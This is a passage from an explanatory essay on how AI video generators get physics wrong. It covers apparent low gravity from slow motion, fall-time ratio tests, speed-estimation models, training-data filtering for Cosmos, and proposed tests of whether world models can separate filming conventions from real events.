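*RigidBench* (2026) tested eight generators, including Veo 3.1, Kling 3.0 and Seedance 2.0, on 100 examples of moving solid objects. It scored the videos on how similar their whole frames looked to a reference and on how closely the objects followed the reference path. The two rankings were almost opposite. Wan 2.2 had the most similar frames, while the two versions of Seedance 2.0 had the most accurate paths and the least similar frames. A developer who chose a model for a robot by frame similarity would therefore pick one with less accurate motion.

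The most revealing study is probably *Motion Without State* (2026), which tracked a ball in over 5,000 videos from nine generators. On a real track with dips, a ball is fastest at the bottom of a dip because it gains speed all the way down. In eight of the nine generators, it was fastest before the bottom, closer to the steepest part. The ball's speed in these videos seems to depend on the slope at each moment rather than on the speed it has already gained.

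A generator might still follow consistent physical rules that differ from ours. To check this, the researchers worked out a rule from each generator's videos of a single bounce and used it to predict the result of three bounces. The rule improved the predictions for only one of the six generators they could test. They also found that the wording of the prompt strongly affected standard physics scores, and they recommend comparing every result with one from a neutral prompt.

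Getting one physical effect right is weak evidence that a video generator will get others right. In *Principia* (2026), one video correctly shows a solid cylinder finishing ahead of a hollow one, which requires getting their rotation right, but others wrongly show blocks of different mass travelling the same distance after a spring pushes them. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* found significant faults in the physical realism of robot videos across 25 models.

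Today's generators are good at showing the right things but often get what happens to them wrong. These studies can't establish how many of the mistakes come from film conventions, because films don't systematically misrepresent how a cylinder rolls, so speed is a better thing to test.

### Weak gravity or slow motion?

A ball that falls from height *h* in time *t* has an acceleration of

g = 2h/t².

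On Earth, a falling object accelerates at about 9.81 metres per second squared, so a fall of two metres takes 0.64 seconds. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, gave six generators a picture of a ball at a known height and timed its fall in the generated videos. The average acceleration ranged from 1.51 to 2.27, close to gravity on the Moon.

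Slow motion is an obvious suspect. At half speed every fall takes twice as long, and because the time in the formula is squared, gravity appears to be a quarter of its real value. In general,

apparent gravity = real gravity × (playback speed)².

The smaller Wan model's average of 1.81 is what a viewer would measure in real footage played at about 43% of its true speed. If the generators had simply learned to produce slow-motion video, speeding up all of a model's videos by the same factor should fix them. Thozhiyoor and colleagues worked out that factor from some of the videos and applied it to others.

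| Generator | Average gravity | Median after speeding up | Range after speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 2.27 | 8.50 | 1.3–29 |
| Wan 14B | 2.18 | 7.78 | 1.8–321 |
| Hunyuan | 1.97 | 7.06 | 1.6–105 |
| Cosmos 2B | 1.85 | 7.24 | 1.4–70 |
| Wan 5B | 1.81 | 7.22 | 1.8–49 |
| Cosmos 14B | 1.51 | 7.19 | 1.8–76 |

The typical fall was now much closer to the truth, but the range was enormous, so each video seemed to have its own gravity.

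A second test avoids the question of speed altogether. If two balls start falling together from heights h₁ and h₂, then

t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂.

Gravity and playback speed don't affect the ratio between two balls' fall times. A ball dropped from four metres takes twice as long to land as one dropped from one metre, whether on Earth, on the Moon or in slow motion. The generators broke this rule too. In Veo 3's videos, the upper ball took on average about seven frames longer than the lower one to cover the same distance, while in the smaller Wan model's videos it took about four frames less. Slow motion can't produce these differences, so at least some of the error is bad physics rather than faithful imitation of film.

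Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse of Motion*, trained a model to estimate from a video's motion how much real time passes between frames. They tested 16 generators on 100 prompts that covered all kinds of scenes and never mentioned slow motion, yet every generator's videos moved too slowly on average. The smallest Wan 2.1 model came closest, at about 91% of real speed. Sora 2 was at 83%, Veo 3.1 Fast at 67% and InfinityStar below half. In one Sora 2 video, a hummingbird hawk-moth beats its wings slowly, as if a high-speed camera had filmed it.

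The meter isn't very reliable. In *Seeing Fast and Slow*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested it on 111 videos of known speed. Its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 3.3, compared with 1.9 for their own model and 1.6 for human experts. But many slow-motion videos are far slower than anything the meter was trained on, and people's preferences support its estimates for ordinary clips. In 1,490 comparisons between generated videos and versions retimed by Gao and colleagues, people much preferred the retimed versions.

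Researchers disagree about the cause. Gao and colleagues blame the training data, which mixes normal footage, slow motion and time-lapse without labeling which is which. Wu and colleagues think models never learn that speed can vary because most training footage runs at an ordinary speed. Thozhiyoor and colleagues list slow-motion footage as one of four possible causes, which also include the way generators compress time and training that rewards videos for looking good. None of the three groups tested whether slow-motion footage is responsible by removing it and training again.

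Slow motion isn't wrong in itself, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They object to getting it without asking.

### Sorting the footage

Developers already try to remove some conventions from the data. For Cosmos, NVIDIA started with about 20 million hours of video and extracted around 100 million clips for the first stage of training. A program first split the videos wherever the scene changed, so that the model would not learn that one place can suddenly turn into another. NVIDIA discarded clips shorter than two seconds, which might be transitions or effects. Other filters removed static shots, shaky camerawork, blurry pictures and clips with a lot of added text, partly because such text tends to come with visual effects. A classifier then identified the type of video, and NVIDIA excluded animation, video game footage and abstract patterns.

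This deals well with cartoon physics and cuts. It does much less about live-action film, because a staged explosion is still live-action footage. NVIDIA's list of filters includes none for slow motion. The classifier that sorts videos by type would probably not catch it either, because it was trained on labels that another model assigned from eight still frames per clip. A still of a ball in mid-air looks much the same at any playback speed.

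Splitting a film at its cuts doesn't change what the filmmaker chose to follow. NVIDIA also included more clips of people handling objects and fewer landscapes, which suits robots but makes the collection look even less like an ordinary day. *Cosmos 3* (2026) still sorts and filters its data, and adds synthetic images and video. It keeps most synthetic images only if they score high enough for photorealism, but an impossible scene can pass that test because it measures how a picture looks.

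Developers can label footage instead of throwing it away. Cosmos tags clips with the type of camera movement, such as a pan or a zoom, and some image developers record a picture's style in its caption. Captions that named slow motion, animation or film drama would help a generator distinguish them but, like the labels on the Viking pictures, wouldn't show it which ones depict the world accurately. A captioning model that sees only a few frames may also miss a clip's speed, and describing the speed in a prompt can have little effect. Wu and colleagues found that asking Wan 2.1 for "slow-motion" and "ultra slow-motion" produced about the same amount of movement.

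Researchers got better control of speed in generated videos by giving it to the generator as a separate input, with ten levels from a hundredth of real speed up to normal. This required speed labels for thousands of clips. Slowing down a video with its original sound lowers the pitch, so they used pitch changes to find over 8,000 places where the speed changed. They then trained a model to recognise speed changes from the picture alone, which it did with 92% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for Gemini 2.5. They trained a second model to estimate speed by requiring its estimate to be *k* times higher when a clip was played *k* times faster, and used a few videos of known speed to set the scale. The method can still mistake people who deliberately move slowly for slow motion.

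A third approach trains on footage paired with a record of the actions that caused the events in it. After general training, NVIDIA fine-tuned Cosmos on robot videos and the commands the robots received, and it did similar work for driving. This data lets the model attribute a cup's movement to the robot's push rather than to the demands of a story, and no director controls the robot's camera. But such recordings cover a narrow range of situations, and the model still starts from weights learned from web video.

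### Two worlds that make the same film

A deeper problem than dirty data is that, if every record passes through some convention, the same footage can come from different worlds filmed in different ways. This is the same problem as with the horned Vikings, but a falling ball shows it more clearly. Suppose that balls fall with an acceleration of 2.45 m/s² in every clip a model has seen.

| Real gravity | Playback speed | Gravity on screen |
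|---|---|---|
| 9.81 | one half | 2.45 |
| 2.45 | normal | 2.45 |
| 39.24 | one quarter | 2.45 |

All three rows fit the footage perfectly, and so do infinitely many others. More clips of falling balls wouldn't narrow them down.

A source label settles it at once. If the clips say "half speed", and the label is right, gravity must be 9.81.

A different kind of record can also show whether gravity was weak or the footage was slowed. A weight on a spring bounces at a rate that doesn't depend on gravity. Suppose the model has learned from live broadcasts that a toy of this kind bounces once a second, but in the clips the same toy takes two seconds per bounce. Half-speed playback would explain the difference, while weak gravity would not. Voices an octave too low would also suggest half-speed playback.

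A model that controls a robot could also drop a ball from two metres and time the fall with the robot's own clock. It will measure 0.64 seconds if gravity is 9.81 m/s² and 1.28 seconds if gravity is 2.45 m/s², and video editing can't affect the result. This is the strongest of the three methods for anything a robot can reach. For historical subjects such as the Viking Age, a model has only labels and the disagreements between sources.

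### Could watching be enough?

*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether passively watching video can produce a true model of how the world changes, or whether that requires action or some explicit physics. The case for watching is stronger than the falling ball example suggests, because real footage is so varied. It contains springs, voices and clocks, and it includes broadcasts and home videos as well as films. Comparing one kind of footage with another often reveals the conventions of each.

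Kang and colleagues' experiments support this up to a point. In their more complicated scenes, each video combined a red ball with four of eight types of object, such as jars, bars and sticks, which fell and hit each other. When a model had trained on only six combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of new combinations physically implausible. That fell to 18% with 30 combinations and 10% with 60. The amount of video also grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but more video alone had not helped in the simpler scenes. The models also predicted unfamiliar collisions fairly well if the training set surrounded them with faster and slower examples. A training set that covers nearly everything people do may therefore leave few everyday cases outside its range, even if the model never learns the underlying law.

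Models can learn to detect filming conventions from the picture, too. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) tested models on clips whose playback speed changed halfway through, a kind of clip that their training on speed had not included. Its specially trained models scored between 92.5% and 99.2%, while other open models scored between 19.4% and 51.9%.

A generator may already have learned most of the physics it needs. Thozhiyoor and colleagues trained the smaller Wan model further on only 100 simulated clips of a single falling ball. The average gravity in its videos rose from 1.81 to 6.43, and it also improved on two balls and on cubes sliding down ramps, neither of which appeared in the clips. They suspect that the original model had learned about gravity but gave that knowledge too little weight. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) rewarded a generator for obeying Newton's laws, and the improvement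 extended to faster throws and steeper ramps than those in training.

In each of these successes, though, the researchers knew how each record related to the truth, because they had simulated the balls, altered the playback speeds or written the laws into the reward, and they passed that knowledge on to the model. Ordinary web video comes without it. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that such data rarely captures fine physical constraints, and that later training has to supply them.

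A model should therefore be able to correct for a convention just by watching, if only some records follow it and the model can tell those records from the others. It can't correct for a convention that all the records share. Kang and colleagues found a small example in their own videos. When a ball was almost exactly as wide as a gap, the picture didn't have enough detail to show whether the ball would fit, and the model sometimes got it wrong.

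### Modelling the camera as well

A film about a Viking raid is an accurate recording of actors in costume on a beach. A full world model would have to represent the beach, the actors and the camera as well as the raid. If a user asked it to turn the camera round, it could then either continue the story by showing more longships or show the lights and film crew that were really there. A model that can only show the longships has learned the story but not how it was filmed.

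Some tests for this would require little new material. Researchers could ask a generator for two falling balls as security footage, as a slow-motion replay and as a cartoon. The ratio of the two balls' falling times should be the same in the first two videos, and a single change of speed should turn one into the other, though the cartoon may break this rule. Researchers could also show a model a slow-motion clip and ask how long the event took, or show it an edited scene and ask what a fixed camera in the room would have recorded.

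The hardest test would be a video version of the experiment with invented peoples and feathered helmets. Researchers could train a model on simulated videos labelled as films or security footage. Dropped cups and bowls would both bounce in the films, while the security footage would show cups breaking and no bowls at all. The researchers would then ask the model for security footage of somebody dropping a bowl. If the bowl broke, the model would have learned from the cups that the films misrepresent what happens to dropped objects, and corrected for this with bowls, which it had only ever seen in the films.
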